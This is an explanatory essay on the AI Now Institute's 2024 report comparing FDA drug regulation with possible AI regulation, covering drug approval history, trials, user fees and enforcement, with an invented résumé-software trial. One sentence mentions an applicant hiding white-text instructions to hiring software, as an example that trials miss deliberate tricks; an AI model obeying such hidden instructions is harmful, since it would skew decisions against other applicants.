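# AI Now Institute's "Lessons from the FDA for AI" (2024)

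## What the report is and how the FDA approves drugs

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* is a policy report on what regulators of artificial intelligence can learn from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West wrote it, with contributions from Matt Davies and Raktima Roy, and the AI Now Institute published it in August 2024. People had been proposing an "FDA for AI" since 2017, usually meaning an agency that would license AI systems or approve them before release. Lenhart and West think the phrase is too vague to debate, so they consider each of the FDA's functions separately.

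### How the report came about

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation founded in 2017, says it aims to turn AI away from "unbridled commercial surveillance" and from the concentration of power in a few companies. It has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. A grant from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded, supported the FDA project.

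Work on the report began in early 2023, when regulators and company heads were calling for checks on AI systems before release. When it announced the project, the AI Now Institute described two camps. Supporters of an FDA-style agency wanted companies to have to vet their own products before releasing them to the public. Sceptics feared "check-box certification", in which a firm earns approval by completing the paperwork, and preferred to strengthen the agencies that already regulate each sector.

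AI Now then brought experts together for a rapid deliberation on whether AI needs its own FDA. Doctors, lawyers and computer scientists from several countries took part, along with academics, journalists and former government workers. Alix Dunn and her firm, Computer Says Maybe, ran the discussion. Lenhart, then a visiting fellow at AI Now, worked with a five-member advisory council that included Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who has written at length about the FDA.

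In January 2024, the AI Now Institute published *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo of ten insights from the deliberation. The memo calls the "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and recommends applying particular FDA-style rules at particular points in the AI supply chain, the series of companies between a general-purpose model and a finished product. AI Now credits the FDA with making companies produce knowledge about their drugs, urges regulators to ask for proof that AI products work as well as proof that they are safe, and says regulators may have the most power before a product is sold. The other points concern the difficulty of policing products already in use, penalties too small to matter to the largest companies, the unclear boundaries of the AI market, the danger of a regulator that depends on industry money, and the value of making AI firms keep records.

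The memo lists 24 participants, including the organizers, and describes none of them as representing drug makers or AI developers. Four participants (West, Amba Kak, Heidy Khlaaf and Meredith Whittaker) currently work for or advise AI Now. The group knew the FDA well, but its makeup probably made the meeting a weak test of how well these ideas would withstand the industry's objections.

The full report's executive summary repeats the memo's insights almost word for word. The report, which came seven months after the memo, adds the supporting analysis: a history of the FDA, an account of each of its functions, a discussion of the legal obstacles, and an appendix that compares the agency's powers with 34 enacted or proposed US policies on AI. The politics had also changed by then. West and Kak, who run AI Now and wrote the introduction, conceded in July 2024 that premarket enforcement of any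 kind looked like "a distant prospect".

### Three functions and a qualified no

Lenhart and West sorted the FDA's work into three groups using thematic coding, a qualitative research technique in which the analyst labels items by theme and groups those that share a label. Premarket approval means that a company may not sell a product until the regulator has reviewed its evidence and agreed. Post-market monitoring and enforcement covers tracking harms once a product is on sale and what the regulator can do about them. Information production is the report's term for how a regulator gets firms to create and share knowledge about their products. For each group, they explain how the FDA does the job and then consider how a regulator could do it for AI.

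The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a primer AI Now drew on for its account of drug approval, has only two phases, before approval and after it. AI Now gives information production its own heading, though it happens in both phases, since a company gathers data to win approval and must keep reporting problems afterwards. The separate heading made room for Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It also allowed AI Now to recommend record-keeping duties for AI companies that would be worth having even if no agency had the power to approve their products.

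The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects creating a new US agency for AI. According to the report's conclusion, many participants answered the original question, whether there should be an FDA for AI, with "No, at least not in that exact form." That answer rules out a copy of the FDA but leaves other options open. AI Now thinks the FDA's approach carries over best to applications, which are AI products built for a particular use, such as screening job applicants. It thinks the approach carries over much less well to foundation models, the general-purpose models that many different products are built on.

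It is hard to tell how far the participants agreed. In the methods section, AI Now describes the January memo as representing "the rough consensus that emerged" from the workshop, but in the conclusion it writes that the group neither sought nor reached consensus "or any clear set of findings". The memo's own wording, that the group "did not always arrive at consensus", is probably the most accurate. AI Now attributes no finding to any individual, so a reader cannot tell which of the ten insights had wide support. It seems safest to read them as the conclusions of Lenhart, West and their colleagues after a serious conversation with experts, and to judge each by the argument given for it.

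### How scandals built the FDA's powers

Until the late nineteenth century, American drug makers worked under almost no regulation. Then journalists exposed the trade in patent medicines, which were sold with extravagant claims and sometimes contained dangerous ingredients. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which barred adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade. A chemistry office in the Department of Agriculture enforced the law, and the office's regulatory arm took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930.

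The 1906 act did not require anyone to show that a drug was safe or effective before selling it. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the Supreme Court narrowed the act's labelling rule in 1911, holding that it covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity but not false promises of a cure. Congress amended the act a year later to cover such promises, but the amendment required proof of intent to defraud the buyer, which was difficult to provide.

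By 1933 the FDA wanted a new law. Its staff put together an exhibition of products that the existing law permitted, including a worthless diabetes remedy, a radium tonic that killed its users slowly, and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman. A bill to replace the law still sat in Congress for five years. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits a 1937 disaster with getting it passed. A Tennessee company had brought out a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs effective against bacterial infection, that was meant to appeal to children. The company had not tested it, and the solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison closely related to antifreeze. The drug killed 107 people, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

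In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the United States began requiring proof that drugs work. Doctors in western Europe had given thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the US market, but the disaster was still the main reason the agency gained new powers. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required manufacturers to demonstrate effectiveness through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, and to report serious side effects once a drug was on sale. The new standard also applied to older drugs, and in 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate 4,000 that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. When the drug company Upjohn fought the new rules, a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success alone is not substantial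 evidence that a drug is safe and effective.

The AI Now Institute presents all this as a history of public scandals. That fits the first three laws well, though the scandals explain when those laws passed better than what they contained. Members of Congress had introduced more than 100 food and drug bills in the roughly 25 years before the 1906 act, and the campaign for the 1938 act was already about four years old when the elixir went on sale.

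The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 does not fit the scandal account well, because Congress passed it in response to a backlog of applications waiting for review. The law required drug companies to pay fees that the FDA would use to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it made decisions. Whether the fees also gave the companies influence is disputed. The Congressional Research Service sees a long-standing tension in the FDA's history between getting drugs to patients and first making sure they are safe and effective. The 1992 law was an effort to get drugs to patients faster.

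In 2004 the FDA advised doctors to limit their use of Cox-2 painkillers, after trials suggested a higher risk of heart attack and stroke. Pressure for stricter regulation followed, and in 2007 the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act widened the agency's authority over drug safety. More important for AI Now's purposes, the act required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs and required companies to release some of their own data.

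The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. AI Now compares this with the $430 million that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency that has done much of the AI enforcement in the United States, received in 2023. The FDA's budget is much larger, but it also covers food, cosmetics, medical devices and more.

The FDA is not legally independent, although AI Now introduces its subject under the heading "Why an independent agency?" The agency is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary overruled it in 2011 on wider access to emergency contraception. The politics of the COVID-19 pandemic led some people to propose making it independent. Its leadership remains unsettled, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported on 1 December that some analysts expect the agency to have no full-time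 chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

### A drug's path to market

The FDA's formal involvement begins when a company wants to test a drug on people, after researchers have studied the compound in the laboratory and in animals. The company files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal data, the study design, the lead investigator's qualifications and the written approval of an institutional review board. This committee checks that volunteers will know the drug is experimental and that the study minimizes the risks to them. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may start. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, described a new attempt to shorten the time before trials begin by pairing drug makers with research institutions.

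Drugs usually go through three phases of clinical trials before approval. In Phase I, a small number of volunteers take the drug so the company can set the dose, track how the body processes it and detect acute side effects. In Phases II and III, the company gives the drug to larger groups of people who have the disease it is meant to treat. The company continues to monitor for harm, but these phases mainly test efficacy, which is whether the drug does what its maker claims under controlled conditions, judged by an outcome agreed in advance. A company can drop the drug after any phase, and will if it no longer looks worth the investment.

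If the results are good, the company submits a new drug application to sell the product. This holds the trial results, the chemical description of the drug, an account of the factory and its quality controls, the proposed label, and the "indication", which is the disease the drug is for and the patients who would take it. FDA reviewers then work through three questions:

1. Is the drug safe and effective for its proposed use, and do the benefits outweigh the risks?
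2. Is the proposed label appropriate, and what should it contain?
3. Are the manufacturing methods and controls good enough to keep the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity constant?

FDA staff write separate assessments of the medical, chemical, statistical and other evidence, and inspect the plants where the company will make the drug. For some applications the agency convenes a panel of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows but doesn't have to. The law allows 180 days for a decision unless the agency and the company agree on a longer period. In practice a standard review takes about ten months, and the goal for a priority review is six. The FDA pauses the clock while it waits for missing information.

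The FDA's default standard of evidence has changed since AI Now's report was published. The statute requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA traditionally took to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled Phase III trials, with room for exceptions. In February 2026, two senior officials, including Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, announced that the default would drop to one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies, data from a related disease or the record of similar drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former FDA leaders who spoke to Al-Faruque (2026) for *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* had concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

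The change was less abrupt than it sounds, because Congress had permitted approval on a single trial since 1997. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval was already one. People who cite the FDA as the strict standard AI should meet should probably consider the agency's recent practice rather than the textbook account.

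The FDA can approve a drug outright or attach conditions, such as requiring further trials after the drug goes on sale or restricting who can distribute it. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal. If it later wants to change an approved drug, it can file a supplement to its original application instead of starting again. Approval also fixes the drug's label. The drug is approved only for the uses listed there, and the company may promote it only for those uses.

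## Approval before sale and the evidence it produces

By the time the FDA decides on a new drug, the company has usually spent years and many millions of dollars on trials, and it will earn nothing from American patients if the agency rejects the drug. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA is strongest at this point, because a company that needs approval has a strong reason to produce the evidence the agency asks for. The company also has to prove that the drug works and is safe enough to sell, whereas a regulator that acts after the sale has to find the harm and prove it. Most drug companies will need approval for another product later, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

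Few AI products go through anything like this approval process. American regulators mostly enforce the law on AI after a product is in use, often because a journalist, an outside researcher or a whistleblower has found a problem. AI Now objects that this leaves the hardest work to people with little money and favors victims who can attract publicity. Enforcement also often comes too late to repair the damage.

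Some AI products do face checks before sale. Apple and Google review apps under their own rules before listing them. Federal agencies can set conditions for the software they buy, and the FDA reviews some medical AI as a device. A company selling résumé-screening software to private employers would probably face none of these checks.

### End points and the weighing of benefit against harm

Before a trial, FDA staff and the company agree on the outcome that will count, called the end point. Fixing it in advance makes it harder for the company to take many measurements and report whichever came out well. The agency has some freedom in what evidence it accepts, and can approve a drug for a rare disease on a small trial because patients are hard to find. AI Now thinks a regulator of AI could likewise fit the test to the use, and that this would answer some of the complaints about cost.

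The obvious end point for a cancer drug trial is survival, but that can take years to measure. A trial may instead use a surrogate end point, such as whether tumours shrink, which is quicker to measure and stands in for survival. This works only if the surrogate predicts the real outcome, and researchers often don't check whether it does. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, cites a study of twenty years of cardiovascular trials in leading medical journals. Researchers had followed up fewer than a third of the trials that found a benefit on a surrogate by looking at clinical outcomes, and the benefit did not appear in about half of those follow-ups.

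A drug that meets its end point may still do too much harm. Strong opioids can be worth the risk of addiction for someone in severe pain, as Kapczynski points out, but someone with mild chronic pain has less to gain from them. The FDA therefore considers safety and efficacy together, and does so again for each new use a company wants to promote.

### Testing whether AI products work

AI Now criticizes AI policy for dealing mostly with risk. It argues that every AI product will do some harm, so a regulator needs evidence of the benefits to judge whether they justify the harm. It wants developers to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses and what good it does. It also wants the measure of success to include benefits to society, since a product can be profitable for its owner but useless or harmful to everyone else.

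AI Now admits that testing an AI system is harder than testing a drug. A system may work well under controlled conditions and fail in a real office or hospital. Judging it takes people who know the field where it will be used as well as people who know the software. Makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test, which is one reason AI Now would start with applications. Some kinds of product might not pass such tests, because researchers often fail to reproduce published machine-learning results.

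AI companies have preferred red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. AI Now objects that the company chooses the tests and measures, that outsiders see little of the process, and that red-teamers look only for risks and don't test whether the product works. This criticism is fair when a company offers red-teaming as proof that its product is safe or useful. But drug companies also run their own trials, so the important differences are the agreed end point and the regulator's right to see all the data.

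Trials can't replace red-teaming either, so a regulator would want both. A trial measures what usually happens over many ordinary cases and would probably miss a rare failure or a deliberate trick. For example, a trial of résumé software might never include an applicant who hides instructions to the software in white text.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company sells software that reads résumés and selects applicants, and claims that it raises the share of hires who stay at least a year from 60% to 70%. The regulator and the company agree on an end point, which is whether a new hire still works for the employer twelve months after starting. Employers in the trial randomly assign some vacancies to the software and the rest to their usual method, so that the two sets of jobs are comparable.

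Suppose the results come out exactly as the company predicted. Chance still affects any such comparison, because some people leave for reasons that have nothing to do with how the employer chose them. The standard error measures how far chance would typically move the difference between the groups. With n hires in each group, and treating each hire as independent, it is:

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.7 × 0.3/n) = √(0.45/n)

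An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference will contain the true difference in about 95% of trials.

| Hires per group | Stayed a year, usual method | Stayed a year, software | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 70 | 6.7 points | −3 to +23 points |
| 1,000 | 600 | 700 | 2.1 points | +6 to +14 points |

With 100 hires per group, the interval includes zero, so the software might have no effect. A trial that small would detect a true ten-point gain only about one time in three, while a trial with 1,000 per group would detect it more than 99% of the time. The larger trial shows that the software helps, although the true gain could still be six points rather than ten. About 350 hires per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain, but would leave more doubt about its size than 1,000 would.

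Suppose the trial also shows that the software selects 20% of applicants from one group and 14% from another. Employers must have screened at least 5,000 people to make 1,000 hires at those rates, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance unless one group is very small. The lower rate is 70% of the higher one. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is a sign of discrimination.

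When the FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks, both usually fall on the same patient. With a hiring tool, the employer gets staff who stay longer, while the rejected applicants bear the harm. AI Now distinguishes the users of an AI system, who buy and operate it, from its subjects, the people they use it on, and warns that users often have much more power. A regulator that simply added up benefits and harms could approve a product that helps employers at the expense of people who never agreed to its use.

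The regulator's decision should depend partly on how the usual method treated the two groups, which the same trial would show. If employers without the software selected them at rates of 20% and 11%, the software has narrowed the gap. Approval might then be reasonable, on condition that the company keeps reporting selection rates, though discrimination law could still prevent it. If employers had selected both groups at the same rate, the software has created the gap. The regulator should then probably refuse approval, ask for a version that closes the gap, and see how much of the ten-point gain remains. Legislators or the regulator would need to decide beforehand how much unequal treatment, if any, a given gain would justify, because the trial can't settle that.

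The trial also takes over a year, during which the company might replace the AI model inside its software more than once. AI Now notes that many AI systems keep changing, unlike drugs, which are fixed. To get results sooner, the regulator could accept a surrogate, such as whether people stay for three months, but somebody would have to check that it predicts who stays for a year. The regulator could also agree in advance on which changes the company may make without a new trial, as the FDA already does for some AI medical devices.

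### How approval produces information

Kapczynski, building on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, argues that the FDA's core function is producing information, which for her includes checking what companies submit. Many people instead see the agency's main role as keeping dangerous drugs away from patients.

She argues that an unregulated market will produce too few trials, because they are expensive and anyone can use the results once they are public. Patents help, because a company with a patent profits from good news about its drug, but they give it no such reason to look for bad news. A rival might gain from finding some, but every other rival would gain too without paying for the research. The FDA can correct this bias by withholding approval until the company has looked for harm as well as benefit.

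The approval process doesn't always uncover a drug's risks before it goes on sale. Merck's scientists worried early on that Vioxx, a Cox-2 painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, might harm the heart, but Merck designed none of its trials for approval to measure that risk. The key evidence came later, when the company sought approval for another use and had to run new studies.

The FDA also sees results that companies don't publish. Kapczynski describes a comparison of the agency's files on antidepressants with the medical journals. The journals included 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) reported positive results. The FDA knew of 74 trials and considered 38 of them (51%) positive.

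Outsiders struggle to get such data. Reviewers from Cochrane, a non-profit group that pools the results of medical trials, first published a largely positive assessment of the flu drug Tamiflu. They then spent four years getting the unpublished data from its maker, Roche, with help from a medical journal's public campaign. Once they had all of it, they reversed their earlier findings. This seems the best argument against leaving review to private certifiers, who can't compel a company to hand anything over. Review also takes a large staff. The FDA's Office of New Drugs had more than 1,000 people when Kapczynski wrote, and one application she mentions ran to 417,000 pages.

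Some of this information reaches the public. Companies must report trial data to ClinicalTrials.gov, a database run by the National Institutes of Health, so that people can learn of a trial even if no journal covers it. AI Now concedes that enforcement is inconsistent. The 2007 act also requires the FDA to publish reviews. Since September 2025, the agency has released the letters in which it turns applications down as well, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Much of the companies' raw data remains private.

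AI Now wants AI companies to keep comparable records of how they build and test their systems. It expects these records to help the companies, outside auditors, and any agency that later investigates a harm. At a minimum, it demands clear documentation of foundation models, including their training data, because it considers this necessary for evaluating the products.

"Necessary" is probably too strong, because the trial of the résumé software would work even if nobody knew what data the base model was trained on. But the records could help explain why the software favoured one group, and would show when a developer had changed the base model. They would matter more where a company relied on a standard set of test questions, because the answers may have been in the model's training data. Developers will resist publishing such details. AI Now points to the FDA's drug master files as a possible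 guide. These let a supplier give the agency confidential information about an ingredient without showing it to the drug maker that buys the ingredient, and a base-model developer could do much the same.

### How many drugs take a faster route

Approval before sale is only as good as the evidence the regulator requires. AI Now reports that 60% of new drugs in 2019 used at least one of four "accelerated approval pathways". The figure comes from Hwang, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Association between FDA and EMA expedited approval programs and therapeutic value*, who put the share in 2000 at 34%. The 2019 figure matches the FDA's count of 29 out of 48 novel drugs. The share varies from year to year. It was 73% in 2018, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, and 72% (33 of 46 drugs) in 2025, by the FDA's latest count.

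Accelerated approval is only one of the four programs, so these figures don't mean that the FDA approved 72% of new drugs on weaker evidence. Accelerated approval lets the agency rely on a surrogate end point that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a phrase quoted in *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval or Conditional Marketing Authorization*. Breakthrough therapy status can also lead to approval on preliminary evidence, as *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* explains. Fast track gives a company more contact with the FDA and lets it submit its application in parts, and priority review shortens only the agency's own deadline. A newer voucher scheme aims to cut some reviews to one or two months.

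AI Now also says there is limited evidence that the pathways bring patients much extra benefit. Its source for the 60% figure, a study by Hwang and colleagues, is more favourable. They collected ratings of drugs approved from 2007 to 2017 from health authorities in four countries and an independent non-profit organisation. At least one of these bodies gave a high rating to 45% of the expedited drugs, against 13% of the others. However, most expedited drugs rated low, and accelerated approval on its own made almost no difference to the odds of a high rating. AI Now's doubts are therefore much better supported for accelerated approval than for the four programs together.

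Companies that win approval on early evidence often have to complete further studies afterwards, and many are late. One study that Kapczynski cites looked at 22 drugs with fast-track approval and found that companies had finished only half of the required follow-up studies within three years. Hwang and colleagues suggest that some of these studies should begin enrolling patients while the company still needs the regulator's approval. The same rule would make sense for AI. AI companies change their products far more often than drug companies do, so the pressure to accept a quick test score in place of a real outcome would probably be greater.

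### Delay and competition

A long-standing objection to premarket approval is that people die while waiting for new drugs. *FDA's Bad Medicine*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the agency for long approval times, high costs and poor decisions, including failures to approve useful drugs. Critics also argue that the FDA has reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the victims if it approves a harmful drug, but the families of people who died for lack of a good one may never know that a drug could have saved them.

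Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, are the usual example. British doctors had propranolol from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 or for high blood pressure until 1976. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that another beta blocker, practolol, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year.

Practolol is a poor example for the critics, because it damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Other beta blockers were delayed partly because the evidence for them wasn't yet available. A large Norwegian trial reported in 1981 that timolol reduced deaths among heart attack survivors, and the FDA approved it for them the same year. The delays to propranolol are harder to defend.

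Americans used to wait longer for new drugs than patients elsewhere, but they usually don't now. The FDA says 32 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025 were approved in the United States first. Seriously ill patients can also ask to take a drug that is still in trials. Kapczynski reports that the agency grants 99% of these requests, but companies often refuse to supply the drug. She also notes that drugs approved through accelerated pathways are more likely to receive serious safety warnings later. None of this addresses the complaint about the time and money that trials take.

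This objection matters more for some AI products than for others. People could die if a tool that detects cancer were delayed by a year, whereas the same delay to good résumé software would mean some extra staff turnover for employers. This is a reason to vary the test by use, as AI Now proposes.

AI Now's introduction concedes that the FDA is "a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms". AI Now also accepts that documentation could make AI development slower and more expensive, and that start-ups may fear that disclosing details of unfinished products would give larger rivals an advantage. But it argues that common rules make a market more predictable, and that investment in better tools for tracking changes to AI systems would ease the burden on small firms.

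That reply seems inadequate. A start-up would struggle to find employers willing to make 2,000 hires in a trial and wait a year for the result, whereas an established software company already has the customers. Public funding might help more. Kapczynski raises it as a way to study unapproved uses of drugs, and a government could pay for trials of AI products on similar grounds.

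## Enforcement after approval, industry influence and the courts

A dangerous drug can pass honest trials because most trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a one in four chance of including any such case. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approving them. The AI Now Institute thinks the agency has much less power at this stage than before approval, and that a regulator of AI would have even less.

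### Finding harm and acting on it

Drug companies must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days. Doctors, patients and caregivers can report problems too, but don't have to. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the illness, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. So the FDA also searches electronic health records to compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. It can also order the company to run a new study, though doctors and patients have little incentive to take part.

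When the FDA finds a violation, it often starts by sending a warning letter, which it also publishes. The letter describes the violation and says that legal action may follow. The agency can also debar people or companies, or ban them from the industry, for offences such as falsifying trial records. Under an import alert, border officials detain a product automatically, and its owner must then show that it complies with the law.

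AI Now reports that companies recall as many as a thousand prescription drugs a year, mostly voluntarily. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, vaccines and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. For most other drugs, it can only request a recall. If the company refuses, the agency has to go to court or begin proceedings to withdraw the drug's approval, which can take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 based on a surrogate end point. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

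The company can keep selling its drug during such a dispute. The FDA's main remaining leverage is that the company will need approval for its next drug, whereas AI companies seldom need anyone's approval for their next product.

### Why AI products are harder to monitor

Suppose rejected applicants suspect that the résumé software in the earlier example marks down older people. The employer chose the cut-off score, the software company wrote the instructions, and a third firm supplied the base model and has updated it twice since the trial. The applicants would have to show that the software caused their rejection, and a regulator would have to work out which firm introduced the fault.

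AI Now identifies all these difficulties and adds that often nobody outside the companies knows where a system is in use. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the health records that the FDA searches. AI Now suggests better documentation and points to an approach from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that gives each firm in the supply chain duties suited to its stage of development. Each firm would also have to disclose the risks it could not assess.

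AI Now is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because software can be easier to investigate and fix than a drug. Software can log every decision, and an investigator can rerun old résumés through hiring software with only the dates changed. A company that hosts its own software can also replace a faulty version for every customer at once, whereas a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients. These advantages depend on a rule requiring companies to keep the logs, and they mostly disappear once customers download a model and run it themselves.

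### Doctors and insurers as a second line of defence

To make money from a drug, a company needs doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it, and either can refuse. AI Now calls this a second line of defence, which has helped when the FDA's own review was not rigorous enough.

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although an advisory committee had voted against it. The agency based its approval on a disputed surrogate end point, the reduction of a protein in the brain. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, resigned from the committee in protest, as Demasi reported in *From FDA to MHRA* (2022), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*. Some leading hospitals declined to give patients the drug. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, then decided to pay for it only in clinical trials, and in 2024 the maker announced that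 it would stop selling the drug.

People subject to AI systems have no such protection. An employer who buys résumé software does not have the kind of duty to applicants that a doctor has to patients. The employer might drop the software if the people it hired kept leaving. It has much less reason to notice that the software is unfair to applicants it never met, and they may not know that software rejected them.

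People affected by an AI system's decisions can sometimes sue, but only after the harm has occurred. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a case claiming that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminate by age. AI Now also describes the FDA's patient representatives, people with personal experience of a disease whom the agency trains to advise its staff and expert committees. An AI regulator could recruit job applicants or benefit claimants in the same way. They could advise on the review but, unlike doctors, could not refuse the product.

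### Ranbaxy and OxyContin

AI Now does not discuss two failures that the FDA's critics often raise. In 2013 the US arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. According to the Justice Department, Ranbaxy had given the FDA false dates for tests of how well its drugs kept over time, and had run some tests within days of each other that should have been months apart. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, took evidence to the FDA in 2005, but the agency did not block imports from the two plants involved until 2008.

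The Ranbaxy case counts against the argument that approval makes companies produce knowledge, because the company produced false paperwork and it took an insider to expose it. An AI regulator that relied on companies' own results would run the same risk, but it could check some of those results faster. Repeating a drug trial takes years, while a regulator with access to the résumé software could rerun it on the same applications in an afternoon.

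The FDA approved Purdue Pharma's opioid OxyContin in 1995, and the official who oversaw the review later worked for Purdue. The label included the claim that the drug's slow absorption "is believed to reduce" its potential for abuse, which the agency did not remove until 2001. A presidential commission on the opioid crisis concluded in 2017 that the FDA had accepted claims that new opioids were not addictive. It also criticised the agency for not requiring trials long enough to detect addiction, or rigorous monitoring afterwards.

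Doctors and insurers did not stop OxyContin either. Purdue's sales staff had told doctors that it was less addictive than other opioids, so this second check on the drug relied on the company's information. The original mistake was made at approval, the stage where AI Now thinks the FDA is strongest. A regulator can ask for good evidence on the wrong question, and in this case the trials tested pain relief and revealed little about addiction.

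A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing and paid about $600 million. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to federal crimes that began in 2007. That record supports AI Now's complaint that the fines large technology firms face are "little more than a budget line". AI Now wants penalties that could challenge some of the biggest companies in the world, but it suggests no amount or formula. Purdue's case suggests that the threat of losing the right to sell would deter a company more than a larger fine. But a regulator might hesitate to carry out that threat against a product that thousands of businesses depend on.

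### Who pays the regulator

AI Now's main example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the FDA's reliance on user fees. It cites Demasi for an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, but Demasi's figure covers only funding for evaluating drugs. The share for the whole agency is lower. The shares below come from the budget figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

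| Fiscal year | Public money for human drugs | Fees for human drugs | Fee share, human drugs | Fee share, whole FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $689 million | $1,308 million | 65% | 46% |
| 2026 | $685 million | $1,813 million | 73% | 52% |
| 2027 (requested) | $632 million | $1,905 million | 75% | 54% |

AI Now overstated the agency's dependence on industry fees in 2024, but that dependence has since grown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) points out that by law the fees may supplement public funding but not replace it. Even so, public money for the drug programme was no higher in 2026 than in 2021, before allowing for inflation, while fees rose by 39%. Drug regulators elsewhere also depend on fees, which Demasi found supplied 96% of the Australian regulator's budget and 86% of the British one's.

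Every five years, the FDA and drug companies negotiate a new agreement on the fees the companies pay and the agency's performance targets. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page for the current round lists 57 meetings with industry and three with patient and consumer groups between early November 2025 and early January 2026. The count exaggerates the gap, because the industry talks were split among specialist groups that often met on the same day. Drug companies also help negotiate the budget for monitoring their own products. Six of the industry meetings dealt with safety after approval, and their agendas included funding for Sentinel, the system the FDA uses to search health records.

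In April 2026, outside groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA (2026). At their last listed meeting, a half-hour session in May, it was confirmed that the talks with industry were over. Participants asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law, and the agency agreed only to consider it. The agency released the proposed agreement in August. The agenda for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026), held in September, listed a trade association executive alongside FDA officials to present the proposals. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm briefing, says the agreement is due to reach Congress by 15 January 2027. The current law expires in September 2027.

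A strong argument for the fees is that reviews have become faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review an application in 1992, and that the median for a standard application is now 12 months. Critics reply that the deadlines can make reviews worse. Drugs approved just before a deadline have had more safety problems, and Joel Lexchin, a drug policy researcher whom Demasi interviewed, suspects this is partly because the FDA fears that missing a deadline would put its fee income at risk.

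AI Now wants a funding model that does not make the regulator answer to industry. Most of the US proposals it reviewed would rely on money from Congress, which avoids negotiation with companies but exposes the agency to budget cuts. Courtney Davis, a sociologist quoted by Demasi, would accept either general taxation or a levy on drug companies. A levy at a rate fixed in law seems the better choice for AI, since companies would fund the agency without bargaining over how it does its work.

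Industry can capture a regulator through the jobs officials take later, as well as through money. Nine of the FDA's past ten commissioners went on to work for the drug industry or join a drug company's board, according to the BMJ Group's *Journal questions current rules governing financial holdings by FDA commissioners*. AI Now singles out Scott Gottlieb, who joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation. As commissioner he had promoted biosimilars, which are cheaper near-copies of biological drugs, and Pfizer is a leading maker of them. This doesn't show that he favoured Pfizer, since there are good public reasons to want cheaper drugs. AI Now concedes that strict rules on later employment can keep an agency from hiring the experts it needs, especially in fast-moving technical fields.

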